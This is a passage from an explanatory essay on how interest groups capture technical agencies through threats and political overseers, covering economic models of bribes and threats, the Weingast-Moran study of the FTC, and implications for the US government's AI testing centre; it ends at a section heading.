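# Capture by threat and political override of technical agencies

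## How technical agencies depend on legislators and executives

A technical agency is a public body whose main product is expert findings: tests, measurements, guidelines or safety assessments. For example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a US federal agency, crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, analyses the damage and shares the data with the public (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*). It also sets safety standards for cars, whereas other technical agencies cannot order anyone to do anything.

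The US government's AI testing body is one of these. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took its present name, CAISSI, in autumn 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and "the NIST centre" here refers to the body under all three names. According to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with AI developers, tests their models' capabilities and helps write guidelines. A typical product is its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

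Other people act on findings like these. A bad crash-test result reduces a carmaker's sales, and a worrying safety assessment can be used to argue for a new law. So an interest group (a firm, industry body or other organised group that gains or loses from an agency's decisions) may have good reason to want a finding softened, or delayed until it no longer matters.

### Why overseers delegate

An overseer is a legislator, minister, president or senior official with power over an agency's budget, mandate, leadership or publications. Overseers set up technical agencies mostly because they cannot do the work themselves. The law review article *Delegation to Nonexperts* gives the standard reason, which is that people want clean water and safe drugs but do not expect legislators to spend years studying water chemistry and pharmacology first. According to Richardson (2019), in *Congressional Control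 of Agency Expertise*, the US Congress can develop research in house, through bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, or get it from companies, scholars, think tanks and the executive branch. In practice it needs the agencies, which provide information through informal consultations, testimony, budget submissions and reports, many of which the law requires.

Congress probably has reasons to delegate besides expertise, since it could hire more experts of its own. *Delegating for Trust*, another law review article, proposes that Congress sometimes delegates to obtain public trust, which it lacks because people suspect that special-interest money sways it. Agencies must follow procedures that courts can enforce, and those procedures make their decisions easier to believe. *Theories of Delegation* (Hammond, Glazer and Bendor 2001), a survey of formal models, includes a related reason.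 A boss can delegate to overcome a commitment problem, in which nobody would believe the boss's own promise to behave the same way next year.

Both reasons are hard to reconcile with how governments build agencies. An overseer who delegates a job so that people will trust the result usually keeps several ways to interfere with it.

### The four levers

A lever is a way for an overseer to punish or direct an agency. Four levers matter here, and the U.S. Congress and president share them unevenly.

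Funding is the most obvious means of political control over an agency. Congress decides how much an agency gets and for what. A subcommittee that dislikes a programme can cut its funding, and LSU Law Center's *Congressional Supervision* notes that the rest of Congress usually adopts the subcommittee's budget without further review, so a few legislators can do a lot of damage. The president has less power over funding, at least on paper. Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* explains that the Impoundment Control Act limits the executive's ability to withhold money that Congress has granted. The chapters on legal protection use "insulation" to mean rules like this one, which make a means of control harder to use.

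An agency's mandate is its list of powers and duties. Congress can write the mandate into law (Congressional Research Service, *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies*, 2018), but an executive can sometimes change an agency's job without a new statute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to remake the AI Safety Institute under President Trump's direction, and NIST (2025) described the new body as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government.

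Control over an agency's leadership depends on who can appoint and, above all, dismiss its leaders. In April 2026 the government hired a director for the NIST centre and fired them within days, ABC News reported. For some other agencies, Congress had allowed dismissal only "for cause", such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court struck down that protection for the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, overruling a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

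Control of publication is the form of influence most particular to technical agencies. An overseer can hold back a report, demand changes to it or insist on seeing it first. The NIST centre stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in August 2026 members of Congress began to ask why. An overseer could have caused the halt, but the agency could also have made the decision itself. The centre has not stopped publishing altogether, as NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft about how to evaluate the extra ability that AI gives its users.

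Agencies also face plenty of pressure that falls short of all four. The Congressional Research Service also covers committee investigations and, among informal controls, "report language", the instructions that committees put in the reports accompanying bills. These instructions seem to work mainly because the people who issue them also control the money, and an agency head who ignores them this year has to ask the same Congress for a budget next year.

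### A chain of four parties

The public elects overseers, overseers direct the agency, and the agency examines the firm. Each party in this chain has authority over the next and gets information from it, but generally knows less than it does. Voters do not follow every decision about crash testing, legislators cannot rerun the tests, and the agency often depends on the firm for data.

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled the lower part of this chain in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988), a working paper they published as an article in 1991. In their model, a firm's costs are either low or high, and only the firm knows which. Congress pays the firm's costs and sets its reward, so a low-cost firm can pass itself off as a high-cost one and keep the difference, which economists call a rent. Congress therefore relies on an agency to investigate. The agency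 discovers the truth with some fixed probability and otherwise finds nothing. It cannot forge evidence, but when it has proof that costs are low, it can report that it found nothing.

The agency's silence is worth the whole rent, Φ, to the firm, so the firm has a motive to buy it. If a favour worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $(1 + λ), because bribes are risky and indirect favours are wasteful, the firm can give the agency favours worth at most Φ/(1 + λ). To keep the agency honest, Congress has to pay it a bonus of at least that much for evidence. For example, if silence is worth $10 million to the firm and each dollar's worth of favour costs it $2, the bonus must be at least $5 million.

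Because bonuses cost public money, Congress also reduces Φ, the amount a low-cost firm gains by pretending to have high costs. It does this by offering a high-cost firm weaker rewards for cutting costs. The possibility of a bribe therefore makes the regulation worse, even though no bribe is ever paid.

The model fits technical agencies fairly well, since the agency in it can be paid to withhold a finding. But it assumes that Congress, which oversees the agency, is honest and maximises social welfare. Laffont and Tirole concede that this is "clearly an oversimplification", because interest groups also try to influence members of Congress.

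### Two routes to the same agency

An interest group can go to the agency or it can go over the agency's head.

A firm can influence an agency directly, through the agency's own officials. Laffont and Tirole list the usual means. Cash bribes are possible but uncommon. The hope of a later job with the industry is more pervasive, personal friendships help, and a firm can also make an official's life quieter by not criticising the agency in public. The last means they list is indirect. The industry can give campaign money and votes to a few elected officials who have influence over the agency, and those officials then use their powers to change what the agency does.

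George Stigler, the Chicago economist whose work shaped much of the later research on capture, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. In his account, the main transaction is between the industry and a political party, which supplies regulation in return for votes and resources. One of his examples concerns trucks, which were taking freight from the railways by the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

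Industries will work to replace a politician who refuses their requests with a more obliging one. For that reason, Stigler was impatient with economists who denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, for favouring railways. He compared this to criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He thought preaching to the commissioners was useless as long as the commission's political support and the commissioners' rewards stayed the same.

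A ban on officials taking jobs in the industry acts on the direct route but does little about the indirect one. On the indirect route, the agency's staff may be scrupulously honest and may never have met anyone from the firm, yet their superiors may still shelve their report. Any paper trail shows a lawful superior giving an instruction. Capture that works through fear of punishment is called "capture by threat", and it needs a different kind of model from bribery. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the field, discusses coercive pressure as an alternative to the Laffont-Tirole set-up.

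### When an override is capture

People use "capture" loosely, often for any decision that pleases an industry. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss define it more narrowly, as the consistent or repeated direction of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They use "industry" as shorthand, and a trade union or an activist group could also capture a regulator.

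Anyone who alleges capture then has three things to show:

- an account of the public interest that is definite enough for someone to prove it wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the group's;
- action by the group, in deliberate pursuit of the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss think the US case that comes closest to meeting this demanding test is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not admitted any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Even there, they find proof of the airlines' intent and action elusive. They are equally wary of a much-quoted letter from 1892, in which the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a client that the Interstate Commerce Commission would come round to "the business and railroad view of things". The letter records a prediction, so it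 does not show what the commission did.

An override is an overseer's act that replaces, blocks or redirects an agency's work, whatever the motive. Suppose a minister suppresses a safety report and a manufacturer's shares go up. A single act like this is neither consistent nor repeated. It might satisfy the second condition, if someone has first specified what the public interest was. But it doesn't show that the third is met, because the minister may have acted on ideology, to please voters, to save money, or because the report was bad.

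Elected officials and their appointees influence agencies more often than one might expect. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter discuss research on the Minerals Management Service, the offshore oil regulator that many people cited as a prime example of capture after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. Special interests put pressure on the agency, but so did voters and elected legislators, who had given it aims that may have been impossible to reconcile. A study of mine safety in the same book found that political appointees affected enforcement beyond any effect the industry had.

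The standard is harder to apply when pressure reaches an agency indirectly, through legislators or executives. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring the public interest from the statutes Congress has passed. This works when a president pushes an agency away from its statute, but a legislature under pressure can rewrite the statute, changing the standard along with the policy. Intent is even harder to establish. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test may miss some real capture because they believe false alarms are currently the more common mistake. That seems reasonable for bribes and job offers, which tend to leave records, but less so for threats, because a successful threat never has to be carried out and so may leave little evidence.

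Even proven capture comes in degrees, and an agency that has made some concessions to an industry can still be well worth keeping. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public still benefits from the regulation overall, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new one. For a regulation with benefits of 100 and costs of 60, capture that destroys 10 of the value is weak, and capture that destroys 50 is strong.

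There are three competing views of how overseers' power affects technical agencies. One is that interest groups use it to capture agencies by threat, making officials or the politicians above them afraid. Another is that override is democratic control working as it should. For example, the *Slaughter* majority, quoted in Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, reasoned that officials stay accountable to the people only through a president who can remove them. Some political scientists hold a third view, that an agency with several overseers can resist them by playing them off against each other. These views raise the questions of whether threats change what agencies do, whom the threats serve when they do, and whether legal protection helps.

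## How interest groups gain from threatening officials

The theory of capture by threat grew out of a gap in older models of lobbying, which considered only rewards. In those models, interest groups bid for influence over a policy maker by offering rewards such as bribes or campaign contributions. An official who turns down a reward is no worse off than before the offer. If bribes were the only danger, a country could get good regulation by appointing people who don't take money.

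Rafael Di Tella, an economist at Harvard Business School, told ProMarket that he knew several such people in government who still could not deliver good regulation. He had watched regulators push for reforms against powerful interests and then face smear campaigns or long lawsuits, often after their own party had abandoned them. Even officials who have no interest in bribes think about what an attack would do to their families.

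### Honest officials who choose bad policies

*Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models this with policy makers who are all honest and interest groups that can only threaten. The policy maker wants re-election, and circumstances outside the policy maker's control, called the "state of the world", vary at random. Without interest groups, the wish for re-election is enough to produce good policy in every state. When a "nasty" group can harass the policy maker, the policy maker chooses good policy in only some states.

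Suppose that a minister gains between 0 and 10 units from carrying out a needed reform, depending on how much voters care about it that year, and that a group can inflict harassment that does the minister 6 units of harm. The minister goes ahead and puts up with the harassment when the reform is worth more than 6, and drops the reform when it is worth less. If all values are equally likely, the group gets its way in 60% of years, even though the same honest, able minister is in office throughout.

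Capture by threat differs from the kind of capture people usually look for. It comes and goes, so a critic could judge the same minister brave or captured depending on the year studied. Reforms may be delayed rather than abandoned. Replacing the minister with someone more honest would not help, because dishonesty does not cause this kind of capture.

### Silver or lead

Real interest groups can usually offer rewards as well as make threats. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) considers the two together. The title means "silver or lead?" and refers to the choice between a bribe and a bullet that Colombian drug cartels gave judges and other officials. The paper also covers milder punishments, chiefly lawsuits and smear campaigns, and quotes Adam Smith's 1776 remark that a member of parliament who thwarted monopolists could expect "the most infamous abuse and detraction".

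One of their examples shows that punishing a few officials can make many others comply. In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded that 463 mayors resign and threatened to kidnap or kill those who refused. Two months later it had killed two of them, and 222 had resigned. A former guerrilla called this "a tremendously cheap and efficient tactic".

The model has one group and one official, and it uses these symbols:

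- π is what the favour is worth to the group;
- w is the official's wage;
- b is the bribe, and p is the harm that the punishment does to the official;
- c is what a corrupt deal costs the official, in guilt, in the trouble of keeping it secret or in the risk of getting caught;
- γ is the probability that the official is able to accept a deal at all, so 1 − γ is the chance that the official is incorruptible, or is under the eye of a superior or a journalist;
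- β and ρ are the group's cost parameters for bribes and for punishments. A low ρ might mean that thugs are cheap, or that newspapers will print anything.

An official who accepts ends up with w + b − c. An official who refuses gets the wage and the punishment, w − p. So anyone who is able to accept will do so if w + b − c is at least w − p. The wage cancels out, which leaves the central condition of the model:

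b ≥ c − p

The bribe only has to cover the part of the official's cost, c, that the threat does not offset. With no threat, the group must pay all of c.

The group pays for the bribe only when the official accepts, and for the punishment only when the official refuses. Its expected profit is therefore

γ × (π − cost of the bribe) − (1 − γ) × (cost of the punishment).

The costs of threats and bribes both start at zero and rise increasingly fast as they grow, so the first small amount of either costs almost nothing. A group that acts at all therefore uses both. It raises the threat and lowers the bribe until the expected cost of a slightly larger threat equals the expected saving on the bribe.

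For example, let each cost be half the square of the amount, with β = ρ = 1, γ = 0.8 and c = 10. A slightly bigger threat costs the group 0.2 × p, because the group has to carry out the threat one time in five. It saves 0.8 × (10 − p), because the group pays a smaller bribe the other four times. The two are equal when p = 8, which makes the bribe 2.

Dal Bó and colleagues measure capture by a threshold, π̄, the lowest value at which a favour is worth pursuing for the group. It equals the cost of the bribe plus (1 − γ)/γ times the cost of the punishment. Here the bribe costs 2 and the punishment 32, so the threshold is 2 + 0.25 × 32 = 10. With bribes alone, the group would have to offer a bribe of 10, which costs 50, so it would not pursue a favour worth less than 50. A group that can only bribe would therefore not pursue a favour worth 30, but a group that can also threaten expects to gain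 16 from it.

The same formulas give the results when one assumption changes at a time:

| Case | Threat | Bribe | Threshold | Official's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes only | 0 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Bribes and threats | 8 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Threats only | 10 | 0 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Both, punishment four times as costly | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Both, bribes at a quarter of the cost | 5 | 5 | 6.25 | 5 |

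The case in which groups can threaten but not bribe matters most for technical agencies. If a government eliminated bribery but did nothing about threats, the threshold in this example would rise only from 10 to 12.5. The figure depends on the numbers chosen, but the example shows why rules on gifts and later jobs could work perfectly and still leave most of the problem in place.

Honest officials protect the public indirectly, because punishing them for refusing a deal costs the group money, though the officials themselves suffer the punishment. If every official were able to accept a deal, the group could threaten the full 10, never have to carry out the threat, and get its favours for nothing. If only half of them were able to, the threshold would be 25.

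### Cheap favours and worse officials

Economists have long wondered why interest groups spend so little on politics compared with what they get from it. One explanation, based on the model, is that frightened officials accept small payments for favours. In the worked example, the official accepts a loss of 10 in return for a payment of 2.

Threats also affect who applies for public office. In the first stage of the model, before any group appears, people choose between public office and a private job that pays them according to their ability. The government hires the most able applicant. If groups can only bribe, the official always ends up with the wage, w, because the bribe exactly offsets what the official loses by accepting the deal. If groups can also threaten, the official ends up with w − p, where p is the threatened harm, whether they accept or refuse. If the wage is 100 and the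 threatened harm is 8, nobody who could earn more than 92 in a private job will apply.

When threats are easier to make, capture therefore increases and officials become less able. Cheaper bribes have a mixed effect. An official who already faces a group gains, because the group relies less on threats and more on bribes (the threat falls from 8 to 5 in the last row of the table). But the threshold also falls from 10 to 6.25, so a group that wants a favour worth 8, which would previously have left the official alone, now makes a threat of 5.

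Evidence from Argentina's central bank gives the argument some support. An earlier version of Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella's *Plata o Plomo?* (2002) reports that banks there found it easy to sue their regulators, and that a former president of the central bank had at one point faced 32 legal actions. Another former president told the economists that "fourteen distinguished professionals" had turned the job down. The theory predicts such refusals, but Argentina was also in the middle of a banking collapse, which may have deterred some candidates by itself.

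### The threat to fund an opponent

In both models, harassment harms an official's person or reputation. A well-funded opponent can harm a legislator in a more ordinary way.

*The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models an election with two candidates and an interest group that cares about a single policy, such as protection for sugar growers, and not about who wins. Voters dislike the policy, but campaign spending sways some of them. In earlier models, the group's offer to a candidate depended only on what that candidate did. Here the group can also threaten to give money to her opponent if she refuses to support the policy.

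Suppose the group gives $2,000 to the stronger candidate and threatens to give $10,000 to her rival if she doesn't support its policy. If she refuses, she loses the $2,000 and her rival gains $10,000, so the group gets as much support from her as $12,000 would have bought without the threat. The weaker candidate also gives support worth about $8,000, though the group pays him nothing, because otherwise it would give the stronger candidate $10,000 instead of $2,000. The group never gives the $10,000 to either candidate, so nobody sees it. In close races the group may get support from both candidates without spending anything.

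The sugar industry is their main illustration. The General Accounting Office estimated that the federal sugar programme brought producers over $1 billion in 1998. The industry's political action committees (the bodies through which US interest groups give to campaigns) contributed $2.8 million over the two-year election cycle. Eleven of the 17 committees had at least $10,000 in reserve, the most a committee could legally give one candidate. If all eleven threatened every winner of a House seat with that amount, the threats would total $48 million, 40 times what the industry's committees gave in House races.

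This calculation is clever, but its $48 million figure is generous. The 17 committees had only about $800,000 between them, enough to fully punish about seven members of the House. The threats work as long as few members defy the industry, but they would fail if fifty did so together. Even taken at face value, $48 million is about a twentieth of one year's gain.

Chamon and Kaplan also tested the model on House elections from 1984 to 1990. They separated committees that gave at least three-quarters of their money to one party from those that spread it more evenly, and treated the second kind as groups that wanted policies rather than a particular winner. These groups almost never split their money between the candidates in a very close race, as older models predict they would. In races where the winner got 51% of the vote or less, money that the same committee had given to both sides made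 up only 7.4% of the total. These committees also gave more to candidates who won easily (about $182,000 each) than to candidates in close races (about $133,000 each).

Both patterns fit the theory, but neither is direct evidence of a threat. A lobbyist who only wants a friendly hearing would also back the likely winner and ignore the loser. Chamon and Kaplan accept that explicit threats are hard to document. Their closest evidence comes from the tobacco industry, whose committees gave 49% of their money to Democrats in 1990 and 21% in 1998, after Democrats had supported laws and lawsuits against it. The two main tobacco companies kept giving mostly to candidates in safe seats, who hardly needed the help, so the industry probably didn't shift its money just to help its allies win.

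If the theory is even partly right, the amount a group spends is a poor measure of its influence, which will matter for the AI industry's political spending. The theory also complicates reform, because a lower legal limit on contributions weakens a group's threat, and so its influence, but may lead the group to actually spend more. Chamon and Kaplan expected the *Citizens United* decision of 2010, which together with a related ruling allowed unlimited independent spending, to increase interest groups' influence even if some large groups ended up spending less.

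### Why anyone would believe the threat

All these models rely on credible threats, meaning threats that the official expects the group to carry out if the official does not comply. An official might doubt such a threat, because after the official has refused, a lawsuit or smear campaign costs the group money and gains it nothing. A group that thought only about the present would not carry out the threat.

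In *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2005) acknowledge that the two earlier papers assumed that threats were credible, and they try to derive that credibility. In their model, a group meets a series of officials, each of whom can see what happened to the earlier ones. The officials suspect that the group might be "tough" and always punish refusals, though it may actually be "weak" and dislike spending resources on punishment. Even a weak group has a reason to punish early refusals, because doing so keeps the suspicion alive and makes later officials cheaper to influence.

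In one example, a group faces ten officials in turn, each of whom would need a payment of 3 to cooperate if there were no threat. Punishing an official costs the group 1 and hurts the official by 1.3. The group would be certain to punish any of the first six who refused, so it can pay them 1.7 each. Toward the end of the series, the group has less reason to protect its reputation, so punishment becomes less certain and the required payment rises again. The group can get some discount even if the suspicion is very faint and there are only two officials.

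So the assumption looks reasonable for an industry that deals with the same legislature every year, but less so for a one-off dispute. It also suggests that capture by threat may not be invisible, since a reputation of this kind depends on officials knowing that the group has punished someone, or at least believing that it would. The best place to look for evidence may be a past punishment that people in the agency still talk about.

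### The remedies that follow

In the models, the public can protect its officials in several ways. The most direct is to make it more expensive to pressure them, for instance through stricter libel laws or better courts. In the worked example, quadrupling the cost of punishment raises the threshold from 10 to 25.

Whether a crackdown reduces threats depends partly on which kind of pressure it penalises. *Bribes and bullets* (Lessing 2017) models drug cartels and finds that a general crackdown pushes up the bribes they must pay. Where corruption is widespread and violence brings little extra penalty, cartels respond with more violence. Brazilian cartels turned to nonviolent strategies after the state made its repression depend on whether they used violence, whereas Mexico fought all cartels "without distinctions", which encouraged attacks on the state. The same probably applies to milder tactics.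 A government that cracks down on lobbying in general, without penalising intimidation in particular, could make intimidation relatively more attractive.

Dal Bó and Di Tella also recommend making office more rewarding. Officials who enjoy the job have more to lose by choosing bad policies and failing to win re-election, so harassment must be more severe to sway them. In the 2006 model, however, higher pay attracts abler people but does not make them harder to frighten, because the wage drops out of the condition b ≥ c − p.

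Dal Bó and Di Tella use the same result to explain why political parties exist, comparing a party to the supervisor in economic theories of collusion within hierarchies. They add that voters may be wise to elect "strong" leaders and to ignore bad press about a politician's private life. Both suggestions have drawbacks. For example, some bad press is true. Parties also can't help much if they abandon their reformers, as Di Tella saw them do.

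Reducing an official's discretion also works, because it lowers π, and interest groups won't pursue a favour worth less than the threshold. This remedy is close to self-defeating for a technical agency, because the favour it can grant is a softened finding, and making that worthless means ensuring that nobody acts on the agency's findings.

Giving officials legal immunity would always increase capture if groups could only bribe, and would always reduce it if they could only threaten. When groups can do both, the effect depends on the quality of the courts. In the model by Dal Bó and colleagues, θ is that quality, meaning both the share of bribe-takers the courts catch and the share of malicious accusations they throw out, and i is the degree of immunity, from 0 to 1. An official caught taking a bribe loses both the wage and the bribe, so the expected payoff from taking one is now (w + b)[1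 − θ(1 − i)] − m, where m is the moral cost. The expected payoff from refusing is w − (1 − i)(1 − θ)p.

Suppose an official earns a wage of 100, bears a moral cost of 10 for taking a bribe, and faces a threatened lawsuit that would cost him 8. If the courts are useless (θ = 0), he will accept a bribe of 2 without immunity but needs 10 with full immunity, so immunity makes him more expensive to bribe. If the courts catch half of all bribe-takers and dismiss half of all false charges, he needs 112 without immunity and only 10 with full immunity, so immunity helps anyone who wants to buy a favour.

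Argentina had weak courts, so by this reasoning its bank supervisors had a good case for protection. Mario Blejer, the central bank's president, asked for it in 2002. Congress refused, and he resigned.

### What the theory needs before it fits an agency

Dal Bó and colleagues use "politician" and "bureaucrat" more or less interchangeably, so their model covers a bank that sues its supervisor, but it includes only one official. Neither of the Dal Bó models covers a bank that pressures the finance minister into dismissing the supervisor, and Chamon and Kaplan's model goes no further than legislators. Applying any of these models to an agency that fears its own overseer is an extension that needs its own justification.

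The Argentine case shows why. In 2001 President Fernando de la Rúa dismissed an earlier head of the central bank, Pedro Pou, for "bad conduct". Many analysts attributed the dismissal to Pou's public feud with the economy minister, Domingo Cavallo, though Cavallo denied trying to take control of the bank's policies. The economists list this as an example of politically motivated harassment. Pou did lose his job after a quarrel with a powerful person, but that person was a minister, and the economists name no interest group behind him.

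A group that hires lawyers or buys advertisements to punish an agency pays for the punishment itself. If it instead persuades an overseer to cut the agency's budget, it pays only for the persuasion, which may be much cheaper, and the overseer takes the blame if the public notices. A model of this indirect route would have to explain why the overseer agrees. One possible reason is that the overseer wanted the cut anyway.

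Another difference is that the punishment in the models hurts the person who makes the decision, while a budget cut hurts a whole agency, including people who had nothing to do with the offending report. A director who is about to retire may hardly feel the cut. Scientists may also mind softening a finding more than a politician minds dropping a reform, which would make c larger.

A threat works only if the person making it can tell whether the target has complied. A legislator who oversees an agency but cannot rerun its safety tests may not be able to tell whether it reported finding nothing out of honesty or fear. Laffont and Tirole's model includes hidden findings of this kind but no threats, so a model of the indirect route would have to combine parts of it with parts of the threat models.

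Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models public-spirited bureaucrats who make bad decisions to keep interest groups quiet and so avoid criticism. *Influence by Intimidation* proposes that firms may lobby a regulator partly to show that they could punish it later.

An extra layer of officials also makes a threat less credible, because the agency has to believe both that the firm can influence the overseer and that the overseer will then act. Suppose the agency puts each chance at one half. A punishment that would do it 20 units of harm then has an expected harm of only 5. If softening the finding would do it 10 units of harm, the agency publishes the finding unchanged.

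## How a firm's influence over politicians reaches an agency

A firm that works through politicians is trying to change what an agency expects to happen if it publishes. Suppose an agency has a finding that a powerful firm would like to bury. Let v be the value of publishing to the agency, which includes its scientists' pride in their work, its legal duties and its reputation for honest results. Let q be the chance that an overseer punishes the agency for publishing, and let L be the loss it would then suffer. The agency publishes only if

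v > q × L

This is close to the threats-only case in the model by Dal Bó and colleagues. It adds a probability, q, to allow for the chance that the firm fails to persuade the overseer.

### Why few punishments can mean strong control

In a hypothetical case, ten agencies each have one unwelcome finding. Publishing is worth 0.5 to the first agency, 1.5 to the next, and so on up to 9.5. An agency that publishes has a one-in-ten chance (q) of a punishment that means a loss of 40 (L), so q × L is 4. The four agencies that value publishing at 3.5 or less keep quiet, and the other six publish. Overseers punish an average of 0.6 agencies, and if the risks are independent, they punish none a little over half the time. An observer who counted only punishments would then conclude that the agencies were under no pressure, although the threat had silenced four of them.

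Those four show anticipatory compliance, which means that an agency changes its conduct to avoid a punishment that nobody then sees. The gap between what happens and what an observer can count gets wider as the threat becomes more credible. With the loss still at 40, the numbers are:

| Chance of punishment (q) | q × L | Agencies that stay silent | Agencies that publish | Average number punished |
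|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The average number of punishments can be 0.4 whether two agencies stay silent or eight do. When the threat is strong enough to silence every agency, none is punished, and the record looks the same as it would if no overseer had made a threat.

q is only the extra risk that publishing adds. An agency that expects a 30% chance of a budget cut if it stays quiet and a 40% chance if it publishes has a q of 0.1. An overseer who cuts every agency's budget regardless of what it reports may do a lot of damage, but gives no agency a reason to soften its findings.

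An agency's silence doesn't prove it was afraid either, since it may have had nothing to report. Researchers have therefore had to look for other evidence, such as whether an agency's work changes when it gets new overseers.

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

In the 1970s Congress seemed to take little interest in regulatory agencies. Committees held few hearings on them and approved their budgets and appointments without much scrutiny, and members often knew little about what the agencies did. Many scholars concluded that the agencies operated independently of Congress. Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control*, tested that conclusion against the view that Congress controls what agencies decide.

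*The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, Weingast and Moran's 1982 summary of the work for a policy magazine, explains how such control could go unnoticed. Appropriations subcommittees give more money to agencies that please their members' constituents. Oversight committees influence who gets nominated to run an agency, long before the confirmation hearing, and their staff informally monitor its work. Hearings and investigations take a lot of time and effort, so Congress saves them for agencies that have stepped out of line. Weingast and Moran call them the "club behind the door", and the better the threat works, the less often Congress has to carry it out. One would therefore see few hearings and few budget cuts in the case described in the bottom row of the table above.

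They are also what we would see if Congress had lost interest. Weingast and Moran accept this, so they looked instead at the decisions of one agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. They chose it because by 1979 it was the standard example of an agency out of control. It had tried to restrict television advertising aimed at children, brought cases against the biggest oil companies and cereal makers, and investigated undertakers, opticians and used-car dealers. In September 1979 the Senate held hostile hearings. Over the next two years Congress halted the children's advertising rule and the most controversial investigations, and put new limits on the commission's powers.

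According to Weingast and Moran, the commission had been doing what its overseers wanted all along. Three consumer activists on the Senate's Subcommittee on Consumer Affairs had held hearings on topics that the commission later took up, and as late as 1977 Congress was complaining that the commission moved too slowly. But the overseers changed after the 1976 election, when the subcommittee shrank from fourteen members to six and only two of the old members stayed.

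Weingast and Moran measured senators' preferences using the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal campaign group, gives to members of Congress. These ratings alone correctly predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. The commission had many pending cases that its old overseers liked and its new ones did not, and it could not change direction in time.

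The statistical test covers 1964 to 1976 and compares the subcommittee's ratings with the mix of cases the commission brought. If the commission followed its overseers, a more liberal subcommittee should have meant a larger share of cases under new consumer laws and a smaller share under older laws that consumer activists cared less about. As predicted, higher ratings went with a larger share of cases under the Truth in Lending Act and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses, and under the old labelling laws for fur, wool and textiles. The chairman's own rating had a similar relationship with the Truth in Lending cases, in addition to the effect of the other members' ratings.

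Critics offered other explanations in letters to the magazine Regulation. Paul Chassy, a law professor, attributed the fall in Robinson-Patman cases to the departure of a chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, and the fall in consumer cases to the commission's decision to write general rules instead of suing firms one at a time. He also pointed out that Senator Wendell Ford, who chaired the new subcommittee, had a low ADA rating but a good record on consumer protection. Robert Katzmann of the Brookings Institution objected that the study ignored the House of Representatives and most of the Senate. The turnover on the subcommittee also coincided with more skilful business lobbying and a general loss of faith in regulation, so the subcommittee might have been following a wider trend.

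Weingast and Moran replied that the professional habits of lawyers and economists, which Katzmann had stressed in a book on the commission, could not explain why the mix of cases changed from year to year. They had found that it responded to even small changes in the subcommittee's membership. That is a good answer to Katzmann's book, but less good as an answer to Chassy, since a new chairman or a new policy on rulemaking would also change the mix from one year to the next. (Terry Moe's criticism, which concerns the president and other overseers, belongs with the view that agencies can resist.)

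Even if the estimates are right, they don't show that the commission was afraid. For most of the period it seems to have agreed with the subcommittee. Michael Pertschuk, who became its chairman in 1977, had been chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee and had written much of the legislation that the commission enforced. The only clear test of fear came after the subcommittee changed, and the commission carried on until Congress punished it instead of complying in advance. Weingast and Moran plausibly attribute this to the backlog of cases, and perhaps to a stubborn or short-sighted chairman. But their estimates end in 1976, so they don't cover the period when the commission and its overseers disagreed.

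Congress may also watch agencies more than this premise assumes. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023), an exploratory study that defines oversight as a series of actions, finds that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. If so, earlier scholars missed some of the visible pressure on agencies, and there is less need to assume that Congress also applied pressure they couldn't see.

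The study also leaves out the firms. It links overseers to an agency, and for about ten years those overseers favoured consumers. Pertschuk (1981) thought that business had then taken over. In a lecture that year, he called the 1980 law that curbed the commission a triumph of "business political enterprise", achieved by presenting an attack on rules that threatened profits as regulatory reform. He was describing his own defeat, so he was hardly neutral. Still, the same subcommittee could direct the commission against business in one decade and restrain it in the next, which suggests that congressional control serves whoever can influence a few key members.

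### Fire alarms and who can set them off

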